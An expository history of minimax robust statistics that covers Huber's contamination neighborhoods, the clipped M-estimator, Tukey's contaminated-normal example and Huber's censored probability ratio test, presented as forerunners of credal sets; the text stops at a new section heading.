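# Huber's contamination neighborhoods and minimax robust statistics as forerunners of credal sets

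## Approximately correct models and the problem before 1964

Minimax robust statistics is the study of procedures that perform well in the worst case when the assumed probability model is only roughly right. The Swiss statistician Peter Huber founded it with a 1964 paper on estimating the center of a distribution. He surrounded the usual model with a set of nearby distributions and asked which estimator performs best in the worst case over that set.

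Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since taken up the idea of representing uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, usually a convex one, instead of a single distribution. Such a set is now called a credal set, a term coined after Huber's paper. Huber's purpose in using his sets was practical, to find estimates that a few bad measurements could not ruin.

### Models, losses and a game against nature

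A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, together with the assumption that one of them produced the data. In the standard model for repeated measurements, each observation equals a fixed quantity μ plus an error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Each pair of values of μ and σ gives one distribution in the family. If the true distribution is not in the family, the model is misspecified.

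Frank Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, held that apart from a few simple discrete models, no parametric model is ever exactly true, and he traced the deviations to three causes. Instruments and people round their readings. People also make gross errors, such as misplacing a decimal point, copying a figure wrongly, or measuring a member of the wrong population. And the model is often an approximation from the start, for example when it relies on the central limit theorem, which says only that a sum of many small independent effects is nearly normal.

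Working statisticians in 1950 already knew this. They carried on because they trusted what Huber and Ronchetti (2009), in *Robust Statistics*, call "a vague continuity or stability principle", that a small error in the model should lead to only a small error in the conclusions. Robust statistics began with the discovery that this principle is false for some very common procedures.

Decision theory compares procedures by their loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. If the true value is μ and the estimate is T, a common choice is the squared error (T − μ)². The expected loss R(P, δ) of a rule δ under a distribution P is its average loss over all the samples that P might produce. A statistician who knows P, or is willing to act as if she did, picks the rule with the smallest expected loss. With a set of candidate distributions, this criterion no longer settles the choice, because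 the best rule under one candidate may not be the best under another.

Abraham Wald, who built statistical decision theory in the 1940s, proposed choosing the rule whose largest expected loss over the set is smallest, called the minimax rule. He treated the problem as a zero-sum game of the kind John von Neumann had analyzed. The statistician picks a rule δ, an opponent called "nature" picks a distribution P from the set, and the statistician loses R(P, δ). The opponent is a device for computing the worst case, and using it doesn't require believing that nature is hostile.

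Some of these games have a saddle point, meaning a rule δ\* and a distribution P\* such that

R(P, δ\*) ≤ R(P\*, δ\*) ≤ R(P\*, δ)

for every P in the set and every rule δ. The left-hand inequality makes P\* nature's best reply to δ\*, because no other distribution in the set makes δ\* do worse. Statisticians call P\* least favorable. The right-hand inequality makes δ\* the ordinary optimal rule for P\*. So a question about a whole set of distributions, typically infinitely many, turns into a textbook question about a single one, provided that a saddle point exists and that somebody can find it. Neither is guaranteed for an arbitrary set, and much of Huber's achievement lies in sets for which both hold.

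In *Minimax Robust Detection*, a survey of the testing side of the field, Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) contrast the minimax approach with adaptive and Bayesian methods. Those methods reduce uncertainty by estimating the unknown features of the distribution, whereas a minimax rule tolerates the uncertainty. A minimax rule is also simple to use. It has the same form as an ordinary optimal rule, but for a specially chosen distribution, so an engineer can often swap it in for the old one. The usual complaint is that minimax rules are too pessimistic, and Fauß and colleagues concede that this is sometimes fair. How fair it is depends mostly on how large the set of distributions is and what it contains.

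### Two neighborhoods and the probabilities they give

Call the distribution that the statistician starts from, and believes to be roughly right, the nominal model P. (It may also be a parametric family, but one distribution is enough for the definitions.) The set that matters most for this history is the ε-contamination neighborhood of P, which consists of all distributions of the form

(1 − ε)P + εH,

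where H is any distribution whatever. One can picture each observation as the outcome of a hidden lottery. With probability 1 − ε it comes from P, and with probability ε it comes from H, the contaminant. The statistician does not see which of the two happened and does not know H. The number ε is the radius of the neighborhood, and in the simplest theory she does know that, or at least fixes it in advance.

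The mixture can be taken literally to mean that a fraction ε of the data consists of blunders. Huber and Ronchetti point out that it may also just be a convenient description of data with no blunders, whose errors have a distribution with slightly longer tails than the normal one.

Since H is free, an event A no longer has one probability. The smallest value that members of the set give it is the lower probability of A, and the largest is the upper probability. Nature gets the smallest value by putting all of H outside A and the largest by putting all of H inside it:

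- lower probability of A: (1 − ε)P(A)
- upper probability of A: (1 − ε)P(A) + ε

These formulas hold for every event except the impossible and certain events, which keep probabilities 0 and 1. If P(A) = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the lower probability is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the upper is 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37. Varying H gives every value in between.

The interval for any event has width ε. Even an event with nominal probability 0, such as an observation of exactly one million, has upper probability ε, because the neighborhood includes distributions that give it positive probability. The lower and upper values are not additive, as probabilities are. The complement of A has nominal probability 0.7 and hence the interval 0.63 to 0.73, so the two lower probabilities sum to 0.90 and the two upper ones to 1.10, each differing from 1 by ε. Such non-additive set functions are examples of capacities, which became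 central to the theory in 1973.

Expectations work the same way. For a numerical quantity X, nature places H where X is largest, and the upper expectation is

(1 − ε)E[X] + ε sup X,

where E[X] is the expectation under P and sup X is the largest value X can take, or the limit of its values if it has no largest one. If X ranges from 0 to 10 and has nominal mean 2, a radius of 0.1 gives an upper expectation of 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. For the lower expectation one replaces sup by inf and gets 1.8. If X has no upper limit, its upper expectation is infinite for every positive ε, however small. Squared error has no upper limit, which is one reason why Huber compared his estimators by their variance in very large samples and not by worst-case expected squared error.

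The total variation neighborhood, the other set that recurs in this literature, contains every distribution that assigns each event a probability within ε of its probability under P. For the event with P(A) = 0.3 and a radius of 0.1, it gives the interval 0.2 to 0.4. It includes the contamination neighborhood of the same radius, because mixing in a fraction ε of H cannot shift any probability by more than ε. Contamination scales down the nominal probability of every event by the same factor, 1 − ε, so it cannot push the probability of A below 0.27. The total variation neighborhood also includes distributions that move probability from A alone to somewhere else. Both neighborhoods are convex and are credal sets in the modern sense.

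A small forecasting problem puts Wald's game and the interval from 0.27 to 0.37 together. A forecaster has to announce a number q for the event A. She then pays (1 − q)² if A happens and q² if it does not. When the true probability of A is p, her expected loss works out to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If the forecaster trusts the nominal model, she announces 0.30 and expects to lose 0.2100. But if p is 0.37, her expected loss from announcing 0.30 is 0.2380. The minimax announcement is 0.37. Her expected loss from that announcement is largest at p = 0.37, where it is 0.2331, and no other announcement does better against p = 0.37, so the pair is a saddle point. The least favorable distribution is the one nearest to an even chance, where outcomes are hardest to predict. If the nominal model is right after all, the minimax announcement raises her expected loss from 0.2100 to 0.2149. The minimax announcement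 also depends on the neighborhood she chooses, and would be 0.40 for a total variation neighborhood of the same radius.

### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

The question that brought these ideas into statistics, how to measure the scatter of a set of measurements, is much older than Wald. The two traditional measures are the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the center, and the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the center. In his 1914 book *Stellar Movements and the Structure of the Universe*, the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute deviation, acknowledging that most textbooks advised the opposite.

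Fisher (1920), in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, gave the proof used in textbooks that the standard deviation makes better use of the data when errors are normal. With such errors, the standard deviation tends to σ and the mean absolute deviation to about 0.80σ, so one rescales them to estimate the same quantity before comparing their variances in large samples. The ratio of these variances is the asymptotic relative efficiency, and for the mean absolute deviation relative to the standard deviation it is 1/(π − 2), or 0.876. The standard deviation is therefore as precise with 876 observations as the mean absolute deviation is with 1,000. This result largely settled the dispute for forty years.

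John Tukey reopened the problem in a 1960 essay on sampling from contaminated distributions. He kept the normal distribution for most observations and let a small fraction ε come from a normal distribution with the same center and three times the standard deviation. With σ = 1, the mixture is (1 − ε)N(0, 1) + εN(0, 9), which is one member of the contamination neighborhood of N(0, 1).

The efficiency under this mixture follows from three averages, and Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, set out the general expressions:

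- The average squared error is 1 − ε + 9ε, or 1 + 8ε.
- The average absolute error is √(2/π) times 1 + 2ε.
- The average fourth power of the error is 3(1 + 80ε), since three to the fourth power is 81.

The large-sample variance of the standard deviation, relative to the square of its target, depends on the fourth power. It is one quarter of (fourth-power average ÷ squared variance − 1), divided by the sample size. For the mean absolute deviation the matching quantity needs only the two lower averages: it is (variance ÷ squared mean absolute error − 1), again divided by the sample size. Dividing the first by the second gives the efficiency of the mean absolute deviation relative to the standard deviation:

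[(3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1)/4] / [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1]

At ε = 0 the two brackets are 0.500 and 0.571, and their ratio is Fisher's 0.876. At ε = 0.002 they are 0.593 and 0.583, and the ratio is 1.016. The second bracket has hardly moved, while the first has grown by almost a fifth. Two observations in a thousand did that, because an observation from the wide distribution counts on average 3 times as much as a good one in the absolute error, 9 times as much in the square and 81 times as much in the fourth power. Those two in a thousand supply about 14% of the fourth-power average. Huber and Ronchetti print the values over the whole range of ε, of which these are a selection:

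| ε | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.876 | 0.948 | 1.016 | 1.198 | 1.439 | 2.035 | 1.903 | 1.017 | 0.876 |

At ε = 0.05, the standard deviation needs about twice as many observations as the mean absolute deviation for the same precision. At ε = 1, Fisher's figure holds again because every observation is then normal, with a larger spread.

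Tukey's figure for the break-even point was too high. Stigler (2010) recalls it as 0.008, whereas Hampel gives 0.0018 as Huber's correction, and Gerstenberger and Vogel compute 0.00175. The error made Tukey's case look weaker than it was, because at ε = 0.008 the mean absolute deviation is already about 35% more efficient than the standard deviation.

A careful analyst could hardly have noticed contamination this light. With ε = 0.002, the mixture and the pure normal distribution differ by at most about 0.001 in the probability of any event. Among 1,000 observations, one expects 2.7 beyond three standard deviations under the normal distribution and 3.3 under the mixture. Roughly two-thirds of samples of that size from the mixture contain no observation beyond four standard deviations. More generally, Tukey wrote that gross departures from normality will show up, so the ones to worry about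 are cases of "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", whose effects may be large.

Fisher's theorem is correct, but it ranks the two measures on the assumption that the errors are exactly normal. Tukey's mixture reverses the ranking with a departure from normality too small for a single sample to reveal. A statistician who checks her data, finds nothing wrong and picks the optimal procedure for the normal model may therefore have picked the worse one. The stability principle had failed for the standard deviation, one of the most familiar statistics. Huber and Ronchetti say that good data in the physical sciences typically fit a mixture like Tukey's with ε between 0.01 and 0.1, the part of the table where the standard deviation does worst.

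The efficiency compares how precisely the two statistics estimate two different quantities, and contamination changes those quantities. If the good observations have a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.05, the standard deviation converges to 1.18, while the mean absolute deviation, rescaled to be correct for normal errors, converges to 1.10. Someone who cares about the spread of the good observations therefore has a further reason to prefer the mean absolute deviation, as Eddington did.

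The ordinary average, the usual estimate of the center, suffers less but in the same way. Hampel reports that its efficiency in Tukey's mixture falls to about 70% at ε = 0.1. There the average and the median have the same variance to two decimals, 1.80 divided by the sample size, although the median is a much worse estimate for normal data. A well-chosen estimator can protect against this kind of contamination with little loss of efficiency. For example, the efficiency of a trimmed mean that drops the most extreme 6% of the observations at each end stays above about 95% over the whole range of ε from 0 to 0.1.

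Hampel thinks practice got by for so long partly because nobody noticed the small losses, and partly because sensible people broke the rules. They took the median when the data looked odd, or discarded outliers before averaging. He thinks almost any halfway reasonable habit of rejecting outliers prevents the worst. Rejection cannot catch everything, though, because about two thirds of the observations from Tukey's wide distribution fall within three of the narrow distribution's standard deviations from the center, where they look like all the others.

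Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, names two forerunners of Tukey. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had modeled measurement errors as mixtures of normal distributions in 1886, and Eddington had seen that the mean absolute deviation could be the better choice in practice. Huber credits Tukey with recognizing that classical procedures can be extremely sensitive to deviations that seem negligible, and with giving a compelling numerical example. George Box had already introduced the word "robust" in 1953, while criticizing a standard test for equal variances.

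Tukey's example did not supply a remedy. The mean absolute deviation performs better in his mixture, but a single wild observation can still move it arbitrarily far, so it would be a poor choice against other contaminants. Tukey had also fixed H as a normal distribution with the correct center and exactly three times the spread, and a statistician who cannot detect contamination has no grounds for assuming that it has this shape. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, traces the problem to Fisher's theory of exact parametric models, which did not define what it means for a model to hold approximately. Huber's 1964 paper gave the first general mathematical definitions. It left H free, which made "approximately normal" a precise set of distributions, and one could then ask for the best estimator over the whole set.

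## Huber's minimax estimator of location (1964)

By the early 1960s, Tukey and others had proposed several substitutes for the mean, including trimmed means, and had tested them on a few typical departures from normality. Such a comparison ranks the estimators only for the departures tested, and Huber wanted a general theory.

Huber traced the problem back to Gauss, who knew he had chosen normal errors and squared deviations mainly for mathematical convenience. Later statisticians often forgot this, partly, Huber thought, because they read too much into the central limit theorem. Gauss could have asked what happens when the true distribution differs slightly from the normal one, but as far as Huber knew, nobody raised the question until a few years before his paper.

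Huber proposed judging each estimator by its largest asymptotic variance over the whole ε-contamination neighborhood of the normal distribution, with ε known and H unknown. An estimator with asymptotic variance V has a variance of about V/n in a large sample of size n. Huber used asymptotic variance because contamination does most of its harm in large samples, and because in a finite sample the worst exact variance, like the worst expected squared error, is infinite for any estimator that always lies between the smallest and largest observations.

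### M-estimators and their variance

The mean is the number T that minimizes the sum of the squared deviations (xᵢ − T)². Huber replaced the square with a general function ρ and called the T that minimizes Σρ(xᵢ − T) an M-estimator. Setting ρ(x) = |x| gives the median. Setting ρ = −log f, where f is a density, gives the maximum likelihood estimator for the center of f, which is the value that makes the data most probable.

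It is easier to work with the derivative of ρ, written ψ. At the minimum the derivatives sum to zero, so T solves

Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0.

One can read ψ(x) as the pull that an observation at distance x exerts on the estimate. For the mean, ψ(x) = x (up to a constant factor), so the pull grows without limit. For the median, ψ is −1 to the left of the estimate and +1 to the right, so all observations pull equally hard.

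Assume for now that the good observations have standard deviation 1 and that H is symmetric about the same center μ. If T is close to μ, a first-order expansion of the equation gives

T − μ ≈ (average of ψ(xᵢ − μ)) / (average of ψ′(xᵢ − μ)).

By symmetry the numerator averages out to zero, and its variance is E[ψ²]/n. The denominator settles down to E[ψ′]. The asymptotic variance is therefore

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²,

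where F is the true distribution of the errors. An estimator does well if the pulls are not too noisy and if their sum reacts strongly when T moves away from the center. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, present V as the payoff in a game of Wald's kind. The statistician chooses ψ, nature chooses F from the neighborhood, and the statistician pays V(ψ, F).

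The mean does badly in this game. With ψ(x) = x, the payoff is the variance of F, which is (1 − ε) + εE_H[x²]. The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) point out that nature can make this exceed any bound, however small ε is, by choosing H to be a normal distribution with a large enough standard deviation.

### The least informative distribution

Suppose first that nature has to move first and commits itself to a distribution F with density f. Write s = −f′/f. Integration by parts turns E[ψ′] into E[ψs], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

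(E[ψ′])² ≤ E[ψ²] · E[s²].

The quantity E[s²] is the Fisher information I(F), which measures how precisely data from F can locate their center. The inequality means that V(ψ, F) is at least 1/I(F), with equality when ψ is a multiple of s. The statistician's best reply to F is therefore the maximum likelihood estimator for F, which gives V(ψ, F) = 1/I(F). To make this value as large as possible, nature should pick the F with the least Fisher information.

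In Huber's actual problem the statistician moves first, but the order does not matter if the game has a saddle point. The lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015) describe swapping the order as the core of his method, since minimizing the information is the easier of the two problems.

Nature can add probability to (1 − ε)Φ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution, but it cannot take any away. Its density must therefore satisfy f(x) ≥ (1 − ε)φ(x) everywhere, φ being the normal density. For the normal distribution s(x) = x, so an observation far out contributes a great deal to the average of s². Nature lowers the information by adding probability in the tails, so that the density falls more slowly there and s stops growing. If s stays at a constant k, the density falls exponentially at the rate k. This gives

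- f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k
- f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

Beyond k the ratio of f₀ to (1 − ε)φ is e^((|x| − k)²/2). This is at least 1, so f₀ respects the constraint. The total probability must also equal 1, which fixes k:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

The statistician's best reply to f₀ is ψ₀ = −f₀′/f₀, which equals x between −k and k, k above that range, and −k below it, where k is the clipping constant. Huber's estimator thus treats moderate observations as the mean does and gives all distant ones the same limited influence, as the median does.

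To show that ψ₀ and f₀ form a saddle point, one still has to check that nature cannot do better against ψ₀ with some other contaminant. For any nondecreasing ψ whose largest value is M,

V(ψ, F) ≤ [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ²] + εM²] / [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ′]]²,

where E_Φ is the expectation under the normal distribution. The numerator assumes that every contaminating observation pulls as hard as it can, and the denominator assumes that none of them helps the estimate to react. Against ψ₀ both happen at once when H lies entirely outside the interval from −k to k. The contaminant in f₀ does lie there, so nothing in the neighborhood hurts ψ₀ more. The worst variance then simplifies to

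1 / [(1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1)].

Any symmetric contaminant outside ±k, however far away, gives ψ₀ exactly this variance. The exponential shape is needed only for the other half of the saddle point, because it makes ψ₀ the best reply. If H had all its mass at plus and minus one million, the statistician could get a lower variance by switching to a rule that discards such values.

Huber was surprised that the tails of f₀ were no heavier than exponential. The reason is that contamination far from the center is easy to recognize, so it does more harm to the estimate closer in, where good observations also fall. At ε = 0.05, about three fifths of the contaminant lies between 1.4 and 3 standard deviations from the center, and only about a tenth lies beyond 4.

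Huber also showed that his estimator is minimax among all translation-invariant estimators, those that shift by *a* when every observation shifts by *a*. Roughly speaking, for any convex set of distributions, the most robust M-estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for the member with the least Fisher information. Jaeckel's *Robust Estimates of Location* (1971) extended the minimax result to the two other commonly studied types of location estimator.

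### What the protection costs

For ε = 0.05 the equation gives k ≈ 1.40 and a worst variance of about 1.26. For ε = 0.01 it gives k ≈ 1.95 and about 1.07. The mean has a variance of 1 if the data are exactly normal and no upper limit otherwise. The bound above lets one compare several estimators:

| Estimator | Variance, normal data | Worst variance, ε = 0.01 | Worst variance, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
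| Mean | 1 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Huber, k = 1.95 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Huber, k = 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Huber, k = 1 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.74 |

With k = 1.40, a statistician whose data are exactly normal needs about 5% more observations than she would with the mean. In exchange, her variance is at most 1.26 under any symmetric contamination of up to 5%. A wrong guess about ε makes little difference here. If she sets k for 1% contamination and the true figure is 5%, her worst-case variance rises to 1.30.

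In practice, people often choose k without solving for it. Hampel gave 1.5 as an example, which is the minimax choice for ε of about 0.038. Another common value is 1.345. According to Klooster and Nielsen's *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), people choose it because it makes the estimator 95% as efficient as the mean for normal data. It is also the minimax choice for ε of about 0.058.

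For the five measurements 9.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.9 and 30, where good measurements have standard deviation 1, the mean is 14.0 and the median is 10.1. In the equation for Huber's estimate T with k = 1.4, the first four observations contribute their differences from T, and the fifth, which is more than k away, contributes only 1.4. T therefore solves (40 − 4T) + 1.4 = 0, which gives T = 10.35. Replacing the 30 with T + k = 11.75 and taking the ordinary mean gives the same answer. Huber noted this close relation to Winsorizing, an older practice of moving extreme observations inward before averaging. If the 30 had been 300, the mean would have been 68 and Huber's estimate would still have been 10.35.

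### Symmetric contaminants and the bias that remains

In that sample the bad value is on one side, and it still pulls the estimate upward by a limited amount. The minimax theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that H is symmetric about the same center as the good observations, so that the pulls of the bad ones cancel on average. This is a strong assumption. Donoho and Montanari remark that the minimax variance stays finite for every ε below 1. Even at ε = 0.9, with nine in ten observations coming from an unknown source, Huber's formula gives a worst variance of about 157. The variance can stay finite only because H is assumed to share the center of the good observations.

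Huber knew that without symmetry it is not obvious what the estimator should estimate. He listed three options: allow only symmetric distributions, define the target as whatever the estimator converges to, or choose some feature of the distribution, such as its mean or median. None satisfied him, and he usually chose the most mathematically convenient one. The notes *Optimally Bounding the GES* call the practical limitations of the symmetric neighborhood serious and obvious.

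Suppose the target is the center of the good observations, and H may be anything. The median is then off by most when all the contamination lies on one side. It converges to the point b with (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so its largest bias is

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

or about 0.066 at ε = 0.05. Huber proved in the same 1964 paper that no translation-invariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias. The *Short course on robust statistics* gives an argument that uses only two distributions. Take the density (1 − ε)φ(x) to the left of b, and to the right of b take its mirror image. This density is symmetric about b, its total probability is exactly 1, and it is nowhere below (1 − ε)φ(x), so it belongs to the neighborhood. Its reflection about zero also belongs, and has its center at −b. The two have the same shape and differ only by a shift of 2b. A translation-invariant estimator therefore gives answers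 that are 2b apart, although the good observations have their center at 0 in both cases, and so it must be wrong by at least b in one of them.

More data do not reduce the possible bias, since even complete knowledge of the true distribution would leave the center of the good observations uncertain. Random error does shrink as the sample grows. For normal data the standard error of the median is 1.253/√n, which falls below the median's maximum bias of 0.066 at roughly 360 observations. Huber's estimator with k = 1.40 has a maximum bias of about 0.088, and its standard error falls below that at around 140 observations. The estimator that is best for variance is therefore worse than the median for bias, which matters more than variance in a large enough sample.

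Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, measured the effect on confidence intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true center with a stated probability. They generated 10,000 normal samples for each setting, replaced a fraction ε of the observations by the value 4.0, and computed the usual 95% interval around Huber's estimate with k = 1.345. These are the percentages of intervals that contained the true center:

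| n | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 92% | 84% | 45% |
| 100 | 88% | 67% | 8% |
| 200 | 82% | 39% | 0% |

As n grows, the intervals narrow around the wrong value, so someone who trusted the robust estimate and collected more data would become more confident but be wrong more often.

### Estimators for lopsided contamination

Jaeckel wanted a criterion that accounts for both bias and variance. If ε stays fixed while n grows, bias eventually dominates variance, and the median is automatically the best choice. He therefore let the amount of asymmetry shrink as the sample grows, which keeps bias and variance comparable, and judged estimators by their mean squared error (squared bias plus variance). Under this criterion he obtained a minimax result like Huber's, with both symmetric and asymmetric contaminants allowed.

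Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Higher Order Expansion for the MSE of M-estimators on shrinking neighborhoods*, worked with a later form of this device, in which the radius is r/√n. If one scales ψ so that E[ψ′] = 1 for normal data, then n times the worst mean squared error is approximately

r² sup ψ² + E[ψ²].

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A radius of 0.05 with 400 observations gives r = 1. For k = 1.40, the terms are then 2.78 and 1.05, which total 3.83. For the median, both are 1.57, which total 3.14. At this sample size, the median is therefore better than the estimator with k = 1.40 against 5% contamination that may be asymmetric, although it is much worse against symmetric contamination.

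The shrinking radius is a mathematical convenience, since blunders do not become rarer because somebody collects more data. Fraiman and colleagues kept ε fixed and the contaminant arbitrary. They looked for the estimator that gives the shortest interval with a guaranteed probability of containing the center, whatever H is. Their optimal ψ has a complicated formula, but in every case they computed, Huber's clipped ψ with the same clipping constant did practically as well, with interval lengths that agreed to about four decimals. Only the constant changes. For 95% intervals and ε = 0.05, the best k and the half-length of the interval are:

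| n | 20 | 40 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best k | 1.16 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Half-length | 0.519 | 0.382 | 0.265 | 0.157 |

As n grows, k falls toward 0 and the estimator approaches the median. In Huber's symmetric problem, k depends only on ε, so it would be 1.40 in every column. The half-length cannot fall below 0.066, however large n becomes. At n = 500 it is nearly twice that of the ordinary interval for clean normal data, because the guarantee must hold for every contaminant.

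The notes *Optimally Bounding the GES* are more critical of the 1964 problem, calling it "just a nice mathematical elaboration". They show that it is mathematically equivalent to a problem Hampel solved a few years later, minimizing the variance for normal data under a limit on the influence of any single observation, but they find a deep statistical meaning in Hampel's problem. The symmetric neighborhood deserves some of this criticism. But the clipped ψ is also nearly optimal in the problem of Fraiman and colleagues, which does not assume symmetry, so Huber's choice of shape does not depend on that assumption, although the value of k he attached to a given ε does.

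A ψ that returns to zero gives very distant observations no influence, so it might avoid the bias. Tukey proposed a well-known estimator of this kind. Klooster and Nielsen proved that when the contamination is asymmetric, the median and Huber's estimator fail to converge to the center of the good observations, but Tukey's estimator converges to it under certain conditions. The outliers must move ever farther from the center as the sample grows, and the good observations must make up more than a certain share of the data, which is above one half. The condition on the outliers excludes the contaminants that are most damaging in Huber's analysis, which lie among the good observations.

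Klooster and Nielsen also examine the standard deviation of the good observations, which the derivation above took as known. In practice it has to be estimated, because k is measured in units of it. The usual robust estimates, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation from the median, do not converge to the right value under contamination and are typically too large. Klooster and Nielsen conclude that valid inference from M-estimators seems to require a detailed model of the contamination. Huber designed his theory to avoid needing such a model, and Fraiman and colleagues do without one only by accepting longer intervals.

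### Other nominal models and neighborhoods

The exponential tails of f₀ depend on the normal density being strongly unimodal, which means that its logarithm is concave. For such densities −f′/f never decreases, so a single constant on each side is enough to cap it. Student's t distribution, a common model for errors with long tails, is not strongly unimodal. To the right of its center, −f′/f rises at first and then falls back toward zero, so its maximum likelihood estimator already gives little weight to very distant observations.

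Collins and Wiens (1985), in *Minimax Variance M-Estimators in ε-Contamination Models*, solved Huber's problem for nominal densities without this property. In one of their examples, the least informative contaminant occupies only two intervals at a moderate distance from zero, [−b, −a] and [a, b]. In another, it occupies infinitely many separate pieces. The principle of least Fisher information still applies, but the rule of clipping at ±k does not carry over to every nominal model.

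The minimax estimator also depends on the shape of the neighborhood. Huber also treated the set of symmetric distributions whose cumulative probabilities (the chance of falling below any given point) differ from the normal ones by at most ε, now called a Kolmogorov neighborhood. It includes his symmetric contamination neighborhood of the same radius, but also allows probability to be removed from the middle of the distribution. The least informative density again has exponential tails and follows the normal curve at moderate distances, but near the center it takes the form of a squared cosine, so the optimal ψ is no longer a straight line there. Huber's solution holds only for ε up to about 0.03, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) solved the problem for the remaining values. Wiens (1986), in *Minimax Variance M-Estimators of Location in Kolmogorov Neighbourhoods*,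 found further forms of the solution for nominal models such as Student's t, with a ψ that rises and then falls.

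## Huber's robust test between two hypotheses (1965)

The 1964 estimator was optimal only in very large samples and only against symmetric contaminants. That work left open how to test a hypothesis about the mean of contaminated normal data, and this question led Huber to a theory with neither restriction. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, Huber (1965) took the simplest kind of test, in which a statistician must decide which of two fully specified distributions, P₀ or P₁, produced her data, and surrounded each distribution with a neighborhood.

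### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A test can err by rejecting P₀ when it is true or by keeping P₀ when P₁ is true. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between these errors to a court's choice between convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Mathematics cannot settle how to balance the two. Neyman and Pearson looked for rules of behavior that would not mislead their user too often in the long run, since they did not think a test could show whether a particular hypothesis was true.

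The probability of rejecting P₀ when it is true is the level of the test, and the probability of rejecting it when P₁ is true is its power. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the test with the greatest power for a given level. This test rejects P₀ if the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a threshold λ and keeps P₀ if the ratio is below λ. Here p₀ and p₁ are the densities of P₀ and P₁, or the probabilities if the outcomes are discrete. If the ratio equals λ, the test may reject P₀ with some fixed probability, chosen to give exactly the desired level.

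The proof takes a few lines. Let φ\*(x) be the probability with which this test rejects P₀ after the data x, and let φ(x) be the same for any competing test. Then, at every x,

(φ\*(x) − φ(x)) · (p₁(x) − λp₀(x)) ≥ 0,

because φ\* is 1 wherever the second bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Adding up over all x gives

power of φ\* − power of φ ≥ λ · (level of φ\* − level of φ).

If the competitor's level is no higher, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the competitor's power is no higher either. Fauß and colleagues explain that the same likelihood ratio test, with λ chosen differently, is also optimal for a statistician who wants to minimize a weighted sum of the two error probabilities or who has prior probabilities for the two hypotheses.

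With n independent observations, the likelihood ratio is the product of the n individual ratios. Suppose each observation has three possible outcomes, with probabilities P₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and P₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The ratios are 1/6, 1 and 6. Outcome 1 is evidence for P₀, outcome 3 is equally strong evidence for P₁, and outcome 2 is neutral. A statistician with three observations might reject P₀ if the product is at least 36, which happens when outcome 3 occurs at least two more times than outcome 1. This test has level 1.0% and power 54%, and by the lemma no test with the same level has more power.

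### One factor against all the others

A single factor at or near 0 or infinity can override all the others in the product. Suppose P₀ in the example were (0.6, 0.4, 0), so that outcome 3 is impossible under it. If 99 observations are outcome 1 and somebody records the hundredth as outcome 3 by mistake, the product is infinite and the test rejects P₀. A clerical error is a much better explanation of the data. Rejecting P₀ would be correct for someone who believed both distributions exactly, since P₀ can't produce outcome 3, but nobody believes a model to that degree.

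The damage an observation does depends on its likelihood ratio, which need not be extreme even when the observation is far from all the others. For normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centers −1 and 1, the ratio at x is e^(2x), so an observation of 1,000 contributes a factor of e^2000. For Cauchy distributions with the same centers, whose tails are much heavier, the ratio never exceeds 5.83, and at 1,000 it is about 1.004, so the observation has almost no effect. Fauß and colleagues accordingly remark that robust testing has no built-in notion of a bad observation or an outlier. An observation's influence depends on how well it distinguishes the two distributions.

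Huber required that a small minority of the observations should never be able to override the majority. His remedy was to cut off each factor at a lower limit c′ and an upper limit c″ before multiplying. He called the result a censored probability ratio test, and later writers speak of a clipped likelihood ratio. Each observation x contributes

π(x) = max(c′, min(c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x))).

He added in parentheses that the discordant minority might be "a prime source of information for improving the theoretical model". His test does not use that information. It also doesn't identify the discordant observations, because clipping affects good observations as well. In the example with ε = 0.1, clipping affects outcomes 1 and 3, which make up 70% of the good data under either hypothesis. A statistician who wants to learn from the minority has to study those discordant observations separately, after the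 test has prevented them from determining the result.

### The least favorable pair

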